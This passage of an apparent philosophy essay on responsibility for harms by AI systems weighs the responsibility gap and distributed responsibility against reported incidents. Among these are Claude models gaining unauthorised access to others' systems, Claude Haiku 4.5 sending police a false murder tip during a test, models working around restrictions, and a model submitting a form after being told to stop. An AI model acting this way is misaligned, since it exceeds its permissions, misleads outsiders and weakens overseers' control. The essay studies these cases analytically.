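Developers can also search a model's records afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two such searches. The first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the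 same four incidents and no others as severe. Such searches can help a company correct a model, but only after the model has acted.

### When nobody had enough control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the difficulty its usual name in 2004, when he argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
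2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it encounters after it leaves its makers, so neither they nor its operators can predict or control it well enough.
3. The machine itself isn't a proper target of blame.
4. So for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

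Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for such harms. A harm that nobody foresaw may still be one that somebody should have foreseen. In the case of the trapped visitor, nobody could have predicted that this guard would press the button during that drill, but the designer could easily have foreseen that some press might stop the door from opening in a fire. Matthias's second premise is therefore true of the particular event but false of the kind of event, and we often hold people responsible on the basis of the kind. For example, we would hold someone responsible for leaving a loaded gun in a playground even if they didn't know which child would pick it up.

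The argument is more persuasive when developers have tested a large network carefully and blocked every danger they could think of, but it still does some harm that no one had imagined. Even then, they may be more to blame than a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. The driver has no reason to expect that failure on a given trip, whereas developers who release a model for a million uses, knowing only that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, should expect that some failures may come. They have accepted a risk of harms whose details they don't know, and others can ask whether they were right to do so.

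Someone can also owe an explanation or compensation without deserving blame. If a dog breaks a neighbour's window, its owner should usually pay, even if she had been careful. So the gap is at most one in blame. Matthias could reply that blame is what matters most to people who have been seriously injured. But sometimes no one is to blame for a serious injury, and it isn't obvious that every such case needs a culprit.

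### Tasks for machines, correction for errors

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü would object to looking for one responsible party. They count Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf among the writers who treat an artificial agent as "primarily an isolated entity", and propose viewing it as part of a network in which responsibilities are spread across people and machines. A machine's functional responsibility is its share of the tasks in this network.

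In the office building, the door would have the task of letting the right people through, and the designer, installer, owner and guard would each have their own tasks. After the fire, investigators would find that the alarm rows needed protection, that the button needed a warning and that the door had learned a dangerous rule from the drill. All three problems could be fixed without deciding who was at fault. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü are suspicious of blame because they think it assumes that an error always belongs to an individual agent and never to the system as a whole.

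The charge of isolation is not entirely fair to Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, because their main conclusion connects the machine to its designer. The charge applies better to the word "designer", since hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and it may be that no single person made the decisive choice.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü also answer the objection that blame means nothing to a machine, suggesting that engineers could program an agent so that praise and blame have meaning for it in the same way that goals and obstacles do. The guard's button already does something similar, but pressing it only changes how the door acts next time. When the visitor's family blame the designer, they also want the designer to recognise that leaving the alarm rows open was wrong, and nothing in the door corresponds to that recognition.

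Correction also doesn't answer the family's question, because it makes the rows safe from now on without explaining why they weren't safe before. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü can accept this, since they hold that the people involved stay responsible too. But then correction replaces blame only for the machine, which few people wanted to blame anyway.

### Who gains from the word "agent"

Others worry that people will blame the machine, and that this will suit the company that made it. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people ascribe in social situations, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They reject the common assumption that agency is a property an individual system has to a greater or lesser degree. They cite a study in which some people who talked with chatbots regarded the chatbots as agents and others did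 not.

Companies therefore have a motive to encourage the public to believe that a model acts for itself, because blame for harm can then move from the company to what Timaite and Castelle call "instances of opaque neural network architectures". They also point out that grammar can make this shift easier. English makes it easy to leave out the doer of an action, as in "mistakes were made", whereas Samoan sometimes marks the doer overtly. They recommend asking when people treat an AI system as an agent that can be held accountable, and think this could support rules for the "social licensing" of such systems.

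The motive is plausible, and Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü mention a similar concern, that people might use responsible machines as an excuse for their own failures. But the theory of agency makes the complaint harder to state. If agency is only what people ascribe, a company that persuades everyone that its model is an agent hasn't persuaded them of anything false. To say that the company has wrongly shifted blame, a critic needs facts that don't vary with the observer, such as who chose the training, who released the model and who could have stopped it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's approach depends on such facts, which a critic can use without accepting any particular theory of agency.

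### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had assigned it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

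The site's records list the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. On 9 October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other cases.

The model was responding to its environment in the sense that matters for agency, since the text of the page affected what it wrote, including the street name. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page didn't describe a suspect, so there was no description for anyone to match. The model also asked the police to contact it but left the optional name and contact fields blank. The tip looks more like a typical message on such a form than a response to this particular page. It gives little sign that the model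 was sensitive to the facts that would have mattered most to a person, that someone had really died and that detectives might act on the message.

There is also no sign that the model learned from the result. If its parameters stayed fixed during the test, as they usually do in evaluations, nothing that happened to the tip could have changed them. People at the company learned from the result when they found the transcript, and they began changing how they train and test their models.

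Whether the model intended to deceive is harder to establish. Deceiving someone requires trying to make them believe something false, which novelists and actors don't do when they produce false sentences. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic thinks the transcript shows a model that seemed to be creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view. The message was generic and had no contact details, which fits an exercise in filling in forms but doesn't prove that it was one. The Russian-language article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that a model's own explanations are not enough to establish its motives reliably.

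Researchers could get better evidence by adapting Ward and colleagues' test of intention. They could give the model two offline copies of the page, one that looked live and one with a clear notice that nobody would read the tips. If the model submitted the same message to both, it probably did not send the message to make the police believe it. If it submitted the message only to the copy that looked live, that would be some evidence that it intended to deceive, though it might have seen no point in filling in a form that nobody would read.

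The tip could do harm even without an intention to deceive. The police objected to an AI system "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person", which describes how the tip would look to a reader, whatever its source intended. A student who filled in the real form as a writing exercise wouldn't be lying, but she would be careless, because she could have realised that the form was real. The people who sent the model to live websites certainly could have realised this too, but it is unclear whether the model could have, in the relevant sense.

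The instructions also left this possibility open. According to Anthropic's account in The Pulse of NH, they barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Fortune reports that Anthropic sees "persistence" in most of its cases, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip is a poor fit for that description because there was no restriction on forms to work around. In a different evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. That case illustrates why an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a browser that blocks all submissions.

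On Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's account, Anthropic bears full responsibility for the tip if the model's parameters were fixed. The company could have foreseen and prevented this general kind of event, even if, as Matthias could point out, nobody there could have predicted this message on this page. It chose a test that visited random pages and let the model submit forms. If only one page in 1,000 had a form on which a false statement could cause trouble, a run of 3,000 pages would have had about a 95% chance of reaching at least one. The company has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its safeguards, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new blocking measures stopped all the known cases when the company tried them. Cases are easier to block after they have happened, but the company could have blocked all form submissions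 without anticipating a murder tip.

Much of what followed resembled the response that Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü recommend. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic ended the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also began changing its training, and no one proposed to punish the model. But the police blamed the company, calling the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Correcting the model couldn't address that complaint, because it was about people's conduct.

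Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü say that developers must repeatedly test the emergent properties of artificial agents in real-world situations as the agents become more capable. The case also exposes a difficulty with this advice, because the real-world test itself produced the false tip. An airline's staff know that they belong to an organisation that learns from its errors, but the Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to help Anthropic learn from its errors. Testing on offline copies of websites would protect outsiders, but developers would learn less about how a model behaves on real ones.

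The language of the reports gives some support to Timaite and Castelle's worry. One of Anthropic's categories is "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", which presents the model as both acting and breaking a norm. The police also wrote that the model had submitted false information, but they addressed their demands to the company, so describing the model as an agent didn't protect Anthropic from blame. This is weak evidence against the worry, because the company had reported the incident itself and the tip had done little damage. A company with more to lose might rely more heavily on such language. Or it might play down its model's agency, since a model that merely produces example content sounds safer than one that lies to the police. The sentence "Anthropic ran a test in which its model sent the police a false tip" avoids both problems, because it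 names the company and makes clear that no employee wrote the message.
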